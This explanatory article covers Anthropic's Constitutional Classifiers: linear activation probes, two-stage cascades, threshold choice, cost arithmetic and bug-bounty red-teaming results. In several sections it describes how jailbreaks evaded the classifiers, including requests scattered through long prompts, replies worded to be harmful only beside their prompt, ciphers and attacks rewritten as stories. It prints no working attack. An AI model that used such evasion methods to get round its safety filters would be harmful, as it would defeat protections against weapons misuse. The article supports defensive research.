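# Cheaper Constitutional Classifiers: activation probes, two-stage screening and their effect on cost and refusals

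## Why the first classifiers were costly, and two ways to make them cheaper

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, puts around a language model to stop jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, while others use a cipher, role-play or odd capitalization. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all questions in a domain. A person with no training in chemistry could use a universal jailbreak to get detailed answers about each step of making a weapon.

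The first filters blocked most of the attacks in Anthropic's automated tests, but they raised the cost of running the model by about a quarter and caused slightly more refusals of ordinary users' requests. Anthropic has since tried to keep the protection while removing most of the added cost.

### Rules, synthetic data, two filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of what the guarded model may and may not discuss. Permitted topics include high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them a classifier easily learns to flag chemistry in general.

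A language model without safety training then wrote prompts in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak styles. They also had a model generate new attacks, and they added harmless queries from contractors. Generating the data from rules lets Anthropic respond quickly to a new threat, because it can edit the constitution and produce a new training set without collecting examples by hand.

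The team fine-tuned two language models on this data to serve as external classifiers. One classifies the user's prompt, and the other reads the reply as the guarded model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier updates a score that predicts how harmful the whole reply will be. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

This system had two versions, and the well-known figures come from the second. The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for deployment. For the second version, the team switched to classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly lengthened the list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version cut the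 success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% without classifiers to 4.4%.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, which amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic found the difference not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry, and people with legitimate chemistry questions are the users such a filter is most likely to annoy.

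The compute bill rose by 23.7%.

### Why a guard model costs so much

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it processes, and that amount grows with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). A separate guard model has to process the conversation from scratch. A guard with a quarter of the guarded model's parameters that reads every token adds about a quarter to the arithmetic, even when the conversation is obviously harmless.

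Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, in which the prompt averaged about 19,323 tokens and the reply 607, so 97% of the text that the two classifiers re-read came from the prompt. The team then priced those tokens at the rates Anthropic charges customers for each model. The 23.7% figure is therefore a ratio of prices, used as a proxy for compute, and it assumes that the classifiers' fixed instructions are already cached. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar overhead, approximately 25%, for a Haiku filter on a Sonnet model.

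Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that robustness rose consistently with size, so a smaller classifier saves compute but lets more attacks through. Anthropic instead pursued two savings that both keep a strong classifier somewhere in the system. One reuses the processing that a large model has already done on the text. The other runs the strong classifier on only a minority of the traffic.

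### Re-using what the guarded model has already computed

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers that encodes information about the token in its context. The model computes its next token from these activations, which are normally "used, then discarded", according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the later system.

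Representation re-use means classifying from these numbers before they go to waste. The simplest tool for it is a linear probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use one whose basic form, for a single token, is:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations and w is a vector of learned weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a learned number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability of harm. A total of −4 becomes about 0.02, 0 becomes 0.5, and 4 becomes about 0.98. Training adjusts only w and b, using the same kind of labelled synthetic examples as before.

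A probe leaves the guarded model's parameters unchanged, which is a large part of its appeal. Anthropic could instead train the guarded model itself to do the classifying or to resist attacks better. Cunningham and colleagues argue in their 2025 study that this would risk side effects on the model's other abilities, make the safeguard harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. A probe can only work from the text the guarded model processes, so the study covered only classifiers for prompts and left out those that read a reply in isolation.

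The same study also tested a way to reuse more of the guarded model. It feeds the model's activations at a late layer into copies of the remaining layers, retrained only to classify. With one retrained layer, this adds about one layer's worth of computation, which is more than a probe needs but far less than a second model.

A probe needs far less computation than a small external classifier. Anthropic keeps the dimensions of its own models confidential, and the worked example in the 2026 paper uses Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so if it reads all L layers of a model, each producing a vector of d numbers, it needs 2 × L × d operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues take the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to have 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers, which gives about 377,000 operations. For comparison, they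 use the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a small external classifier. By the usual approximation of two operations per parameter, it needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The dimensions in that example are wrong. The released 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, so an all-layer probe on it would need about 667,000 operations. The figure for the external classifier is slightly too high. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) lists 675 million parameters in the small model's embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and 3,209 million outside them. Counting only those outside the embeddings gives 6.4 billion operations. Both corrections together lower the ratio from about 21,000 to about 9,600, but the conclusion still holds. The small classifier would add about an eighth to the arithmetic of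 the 27-billion-parameter model, while the probe would add about a thousandth of one per cent.

An operation count leaves out the time spent moving data. While training their probes, Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations out of the processor's fast memory took so long that it was better to recompute them. So the probe's near-zero overhead presumably depends on running it where the activations already are. A probe is also faster, because it can score a reply while the guarded model is still generating it, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its own network.

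### Screening everything cheaply first

The second saving works with any pair of classifiers. In a two-stage cascade, a cheap classifier looks at all the traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a dearer and more accurate one. If c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the escalation rate (the share of traffic that the first stage passes on), then the average cost per exchange is:

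cost = c₁ + f·c₂

In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues count only harmless traffic in f because they assume attacks are a negligible part of real use. If so, nearly everything the first stage escalates is a false alarm.

In the 2026 paper's first cascade, the first stage was a model about one third the size and cost of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half as much.

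The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the remaining 0.43, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even if it never escalated anything, the total would fall by less than a quarter, so a larger saving has to come from reducing c₁. Replacing the small language model with a probe combines the two savings and reduces c₁ to almost nothing. At the same 10% escalation rate, the total would then fall from 0.43 to about 0.10.

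OpenAI also uses a cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Its system first runs a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology, and runs a second check that uses more compute only if it does. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts rather than a topic, so in principle it can let a biology student's ordinary homework through without a second check.

### Where to set the thresholds

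Every classifier here produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Raising it does the opposite, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

For the first system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was a rise in false alarms of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. Each classifier could block a message by itself, so a false alarm from either one meant a refusal.

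The first stage of a cascade can wrongly flag more exchanges than a classifier that refuses directly, because a second stage checks the flagged exchanges. The second stage normally clears a harmless exchange and the user gets an answer, so the mistake uses some extra compute and perhaps causes a short delay. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used different criteria to set the two thresholds of their first cascade. They chose the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system).

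Suppose those rates held for 10,000 harmless exchanges. The second stage on its own would refuse 10 of them. In the cascade, the first stage flags 1,000 and the second stage judges only those. It can refuse at most the same 10, and will refuse fewer if the first stage has cleared some of them, so the first stage's false alarms add no refusals.

A cascade can miss more attacks, however, because the second stage never sees those that the first lets through. If the first stage misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses almost 10%. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage, since they only have to find a prompt that the weak model confidently classifies as harmless. A low first-stage threshold is the main protection against this, but it also raises f. A cost formula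 can't show whether that protection is enough, because the answer depends on how attackers adapt to the system.

Sharma and colleagues published the first system in January 2025. Later that year, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published the study of representation re-use, which tested probes, retrained layers and cascades on prompts alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in January 2026 and later at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR 2026). It extended the probes to whole exchanges and used one as the first stage of a cascade meant for production. Anthropic's Claude deployments followed later in 2026.

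## Tests on stored attacks: how well probes and retrained layers detect harm

The quickest way to compare classifiers is to run them all on the same saved attacks and harmless text, and count what each one flags. Anthropic's researchers tested probes and retrained layers this way in 2025. For the January 2026 paper, they compared a new probe with external classifiers.

### Turning many token scores into one

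A linear probe can score every token, but the system needs a single decision about the prompt. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared three ways of reaching one. A mean probe averages the activations over all the tokens and scores that average. A moving-average probe has the same weights, but it scores each token separately and keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half:

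EMA_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·EMA_(t−1)

Here s_t is the score of token t, between 0 and 1, and the prompt's final score is the highest value of the running average. For the suffix probe, the researchers append a question about whether the text contains information that enables biological harm. The probe then reads the activations at the last token, where the model should have the information needed to answer.

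Averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the probe's logit (the number that goes into the sigmoid) is −4 for 995 of them and +3 for five consecutive harmful ones. The average logit is −3.97, which gives a score of about 0.02, almost the same as without the five harmful tokens. The moving average also stays near 0.02 until the harmful passage, then rises to 0.49, 0.72, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92 over the five tokens. However, a few misjudged tokens in a row can also produce a false alarm anywhere in a long harmless prompt.

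The retrained-layer classifier also uses the appended question. The researchers trained a copy of the model's last layer to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not", and also tried retraining 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers.

### What the 2025 study found

The team trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, including some ways not found in the training data, and 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The harmless prompts included many that look dangerous, so false-positive rates in this test should be higher than in ordinary use.

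Plotting a classifier's detection rate against its false-positive rate at each threshold gives a curve. Cunningham and colleagues measured the area under this curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale that gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The usual measure, the area under the whole curve (AUROC), gives half its weight to false-positive rates above 50%, which are too high for deployment.

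The study compared the methods with four separate classifiers, which needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run as the guarded model. Retraining one layer worked about as well as the 25% classifier, and retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The moving-average and suffix probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers, and closer to the 2% one according to the study's summary. The mean probe did worse than even the 0.6% classifier.

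Several of the study's compute figures are illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The illustrative figures include 4.25% for one retrained layer and 0.1% for the mean and moving-average probes. The suffix probe needs about 3%, because the guarded model has to process the extra question. The small classifiers might have done better with more training data, which would narrow the gap in detection.

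The retrained layers showed an advantage over much smaller models only on the unfamiliar test prompts, not on prompts resembling the training data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the retrained layers build on a larger model, whose representations generalize better. Probes can also do much worse on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds. Anthropic's test is harder than one using familiar data, but all its harmful prompts concern biological weapons.

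The study also tested each cheap classifier as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-size classifier as the second. The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer worked best, cutting the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. Under the cost formula for cascades, the probe can escalate almost 10% of harmless prompts at a tenfold saving, and the retrained layer a little under 6%. On a budget of 5% of the full-size classifier's cost, running the retrained layer takes up 4.25%, which leaves enough to escalate only 0.75% of harmless prompts. The probe was the better first stage on such tight budgets, though the exact budget below which it is better depends on the illustrative costs.

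Some cascades outperform the full-size classifier used alone. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so the first can clear many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, while missing few real attacks.

### The same probes on much longer prompts

Google DeepMind independently tested the mean and moving-average probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on shorter prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which the harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

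The table compares the two simple probes with the architecture the team selected for further experiments and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The selected probe uses learned weights to average over windows of ten tokens, then keeps the highest average.

| Classifier tested by Kramár and colleagues | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
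|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 47.56% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 14.15% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 20.65% |

The mean probe fails as expected from the arithmetic above. The moving-average probe finds the long attacks but flags far too much harmless text. Its overall error is higher than the mean probe's because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their moving-average probe averages logits rather than scores between 0 and 1, so one extreme token can have more influence than in Anthropic's version. The false-alarm figures may therefore overstate the problem with Anthropic's probe.

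A better way of combining the scores fixed most of this without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The research informed Google's later deployment of probes in Gemini. The experiments covered only prompts, and each probe used a single layer.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The January 2026 probe has a harder task because it scores an exchange before the reply is finished, while its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies start with the same paragraph, but only one goes on to give weapons instructions. That exchange is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though that paragraph is harmless.

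Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't dominate. They also weighted the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, towards the places where the probe gives its highest scores:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

Here z_t is the averaged logit at token t, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The weights w_t add to 1. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight tokens with high logits get.

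Suppose a reply labeled "harmful" has three averaged logits, −4, −4 and +3, with penalties of 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. An unweighted mean would be about 2.7, mostly because the probe gave low scores to the harmless opening. Softmax weighting puts 99.8% of the weight on the last position, which lowers the loss to about 0.06, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless. If all three logits were −4, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02, so missing a harmful exchange entirely still incurs a heavy penalty.

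With the label "harmless", the same three logits produce a weighted loss of about 3.0, compared with 1.0 for the unweighted mean. The weighted loss therefore penalizes confident false alarms more heavily. This suits a system that stops the reply at the first flag, since a single high score is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

When the probe is running, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because the average requires storing only one number. The team also tried training on the highest score so far, as Sharma and colleagues had proposed for the first classifiers. This resembles how the system is used, but the training signal passes through only the highest-scoring position, which can make learning difficult. The softmax-weighted loss worked better than both this method and a version that introduced the maximum gradually.

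Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that the softmax weights come from the probe's own scores, which mean little early in training, so a token with an accidentally high score can get too much weight. The report proposes starting with equal weights and concentrating them only once the scores have spread out. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's team still got its best results with the softmax weights. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) instead uses a teacher model to mark where the unsafe content begins, which gives the classifier labels at positions inside each reply. These labels address the problem more directly, but *ADTGuard* (2026) notes that detailed supervision often requires additional annotations or assumptions.

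Ant Group's report also supports the claim that probes add little overhead in practice. The company's own probe, which runs alongside the guarded model, added less than 0.5% serving overhead.

### Results on 7,000 exchanges

The 2026 probe read the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third as large, and set the thresholds so that the probe and each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

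About 1.4% of the 7,000 attacks, or roughly 100, succeeded against the probe. That was better than the smaller external classifier and almost as good as the Haiku one. An attack counted as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point during the reply, even if the user had already seen harmful text. As the paper acknowledges, the true attack success rate may be higher.

The probe let the most attacks through when it had neither 16-token averaging nor softmax weights. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Averaging windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through, as did reading fewer layers. More training data didn't help, and the team used only about a quarter of what it had.

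The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The 0.1% setting does little to prevent this, because WildChat consists of general conversations rather than expert biology questions.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes false alarms to the probe's training objective. The team includes Anthropic researchers, so this isn't a fully independent check. They rebuilt the probe on open models and found that a few high-scoring tokens could still decide the outcome, so technical terms made it flag harmless biology questions. Adding harmless biology to the training data hadn't solved this. Their version of the probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows and, for harmless exchanges, penalizes uneven scores.

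At a false-positive rate of 1%, probes trained with the new objective detected 35.55% more attacks, in relative terms, than strong existing probes. Ordinary AUROC gave little indication that so much improvement was possible, since the baseline already scored 97.40%. However, a short stretch of suspicious text can still be enough to produce a high score, because neighbouring 16-token windows overlap and the eight highest-scoring ones can all fit within 23 tokens.

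### Combining a probe with an external classifier

Cunningham and colleagues then took weighted averages of the logits from pairs of classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and they clearly outperformed the pair of external classifiers, which costs more to run. The researchers chose each pair's weighting on the test set, which makes the results slightly too favourable. Equal weighting was close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the tuning can't account for much of their gain.

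To see why the combination helps, the team ranked the attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the Haiku classifier. This suggests that the probe detects different signals and makes different mistakes, even though it was trained on the same kind of data.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found similar evidence in a broader task, detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B performed about as well as medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. Combining a probe with a weaker language model worked better than using either alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model.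 They concluded that neither probes nor language models should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that probes could work well as a first filter. One of their probes flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe screens every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The system then averages the two logits. On this dataset, the cascade let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, at one hundredth of the cost. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so a 100-fold saving means that only about 1% of exchanges reach it. The 40-fold saving in production is a separate measurement against a different baseline. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their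 probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars.

### Attacks aimed at other targets

The people who wrote Anthropic's stored attacks were not trying to get past these probes. The red-teamers whose prompts Cunningham and colleagues used in 2025 had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the new detectors, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet models. The 2026 test also used stored exchanges that were not written to fool its probe. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, but a fixed test set doesn't include those later attempts.

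The comparison may also favour probes. People attacking a system protected by external classifiers look for text that those classifiers miss, and a similar external classifier may well miss it too. A probe could look stronger because nobody has searched for its weaknesses yet. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

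Probes seem able to detect harmful intent through some disguises. When He and colleagues trained open models to use new character-level ciphers, probes made for the original models still detected harmful intent, with an AUROC of about 98.85%. Storytelling was more effective against Google's probes. In the test with rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each cyberattack request into a narrative, and the selected probe missed 42.46% of them. Gemini wrote these stories without repeated attempts against the probe, so the test doesn't show how much more often a persistent attacker could evade it.

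## What human red-teamers found against four versions of the system

A bounty programme tests classifiers against persistent attackers. For the work behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack four successive designs.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

In the original design, the classifier that checked replies was not given the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that evaded the classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered a request through a long harmless prompt so that no single part looked dangerous. In the other, the attacker got the model to word its reply so that only someone who had read the prompt would recognize it as harmful.

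Such disguises tend to make the guarded model less capable. The team tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Since guessing among the four options would score 25%, the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may get unreliable answers. But the difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither attack used replies that make sense only when read with their prompt, so the figures don't show how much that kind of disguise reduces the model's ability.

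An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, then scores the whole exchange as each new batch of tokens arrives. A harmful request that is hard to detect in the prompt often becomes easier to detect once the model starts to answer it. A disguised reply is also easier to recognize beside the prompt that asked for the disguise. The team needed no special training method because its existing prompt classifiers worked well on whole exchanges.

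### The four designs

The first system was Anthropic's implementation of the older design. It guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a prompt classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model that read only the replies. The second system guarded Claude Opus 4 with a single exchange classifier, also fine-tuned from Haiku 3.5. This classifier was larger than the first system's reply classifier and also saw the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so any improvement may not be due to the added context alone.

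The third system, also on Opus 4, was the cascade of two language models described earlier. Its second stage used the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

The fourth, the production design, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on that model's activations screens every exchange as the model writes its reply, and escalates suspicious ones to an external classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits, since the probe and the classifier make different mistakes:

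z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If a harmless chemistry question gets +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the combined logit is −0.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.33. If a disguised attack gets +4 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the combined logit is +1.75 and the score is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would allow the question, which the probe alone would have flagged, and flag the attack, which the classifier alone would have missed.

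### The bounty protocol

Red-teamers had to find a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, Anthropic collected answers from a model without safeguards and used a language model to turn them into a rubric listing the key information. An attack succeeded on a question if the reply scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

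The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), a campaign on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran until 18 May 2025 and offered up to $25,000. Anthropic then moved the participants to a new campaign on Opus 4, so some red-teamers probably had practice before they attacked the later designs.

A reply can score well on a rubric and still be of little use to an attacker. In Anthropic's first campaign, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, by asking milder versions of the questions or obtaining replies so long that they matched many rubric items. The later campaigns used the same kind of grading, so some of their "high-risk vulnerabilities" may be less dangerous than the name suggests.

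### What the red-teamers found

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

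An attempt is a single query, and a finished attack can take many. In the production campaign, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on their 198,000 attempts, an average of 114 an hour. The team counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for something else. This rule may slightly favour stricter classifiers, because they push more users above 5% and so add attempts to the calculation.

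Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail. Participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, less than those in the exchange classifier.

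The production system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues call the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But minimum times tend to fall as people find more vulnerabilities. Even if the production design and the separate classifiers were equally hard to break, there would be a 13 in 14 chance that the quickest of the 14 discoveries across the two systems was against the separate classifiers. The researchers also warn in the appendix that discovery times depend more on the amount of red-teaming than the rate per attempt does.

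Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak in the production system depends on the definition. The paper first defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. Every high-risk vulnerability meets that definition, including the one in the production system, which must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions. The claim that nobody found one relies on a stricter definition, under which a jailbreak has to work on all eight.

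Anthropic has also publicly relied on the distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks. In June 2026 the blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its Claude Mythos model. One jailbreak had led to a response from the US government, and Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

### Could the improvement be chance?

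The production system had 73% fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the separate classifiers, but its rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the separate classifiers' rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities.

A simple test starts by assuming that the two systems are equally vulnerable. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two campaigns together, and 22.2% of the attempts were against the production system. Each vulnerability would then have a 22.2% chance of turning up in the production campaign, so the probability that at most one does is:

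P = 0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The figure is about 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the two-stage cascade, each compared with the separate classifiers. None of these differences is strong evidence of an improvement. Comparing the two-stage cascade with the production design gives about 51%, so the counts provide almost no evidence about which is more robust.

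The three newer designs all judge whole exchanges. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against these designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers, which lowers the one-sided p-value to about 0.045. This is the best statistical evidence for judging replies in context, but it isn't strong. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.09, and pooling three different systems after seeing their results makes it easier to find a favourable figure.

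All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but a red-teamer refines one idea over many queries, and a few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than calculated.

A cheaper system can be worth using even if it is slightly less robust. With one vulnerability found, the 95% interval for the production design's true rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, under the same assumption of independence. The upper end is 1.5 times the rate observed for the separate classifiers and about three times the rate for the exchange classifier. The campaign is therefore reasonable evidence that the production design isn't far less robust than the original, but it can't rule out that robustness fell when a probe replaced full-time screening by a language model.

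### What else changed between the campaigns

Before the campaigns on the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. This could have greatly affected the results, because questions can differ widely in difficulty. In the first campaign, which had ten questions, only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

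Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for highly detailed answers, and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on. These changes should have helped attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. Other changes could have lowered the rates even if the classifiers had not improved. Participants no longer had to use up credits, so they may have made more careless attempts, and Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

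Cunningham and colleagues compare rates per attempt because the systems received different amounts of red-teaming. They argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 shouldn't affect the comparison between the first two systems much, because earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier matters more than the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of red-team prompts. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, and about 14% against the safety-trained version. Adding a prompt classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and then adding a reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

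Those figures show that the classifiers did far more than safety training to stop that set of attacks. Changing the guarded model could still matter, especially if a more capable model can follow a complicated disguise more accurately. It is more likely to matter in the production design, because the probe reads the guarded model's activations, which change with the model.

### Attackers outside the bounty programme

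Bounty participants found no attack that made the two-stage system answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result is therefore not evidence that an expert team would fail.

Expert teams may also get more information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers had unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. They found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing the vulnerability.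 In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced a fully automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic verified the jailbreak, but the announcement did not identify the version attacked.

UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that in AISI's tests of several companies' systems, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

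Anthropic still runs a bounty programme. Its terms, set out in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), bar participants from publishing their attacks, the test questions or details of the classifiers without permission. This keeps dangerous material private but also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### Are probes harder to fool?

When Anthropic announced the production design, it claimed that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output much more easily than its internal representations. The announcement included no experiment to support this. The claim conflicts with the 2025 warning by Cunningham and colleagues that probes might do worse under direct attack.

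Both views are plausible. The guarded model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, so an attacker who hides the meaning from the activations may also prevent the model from answering. But a linear probe measures only a weighted sum of the activations, so the attacker could get both a low score and a useful answer if the model represents the harmful meaning in a way that contributes little to that sum.

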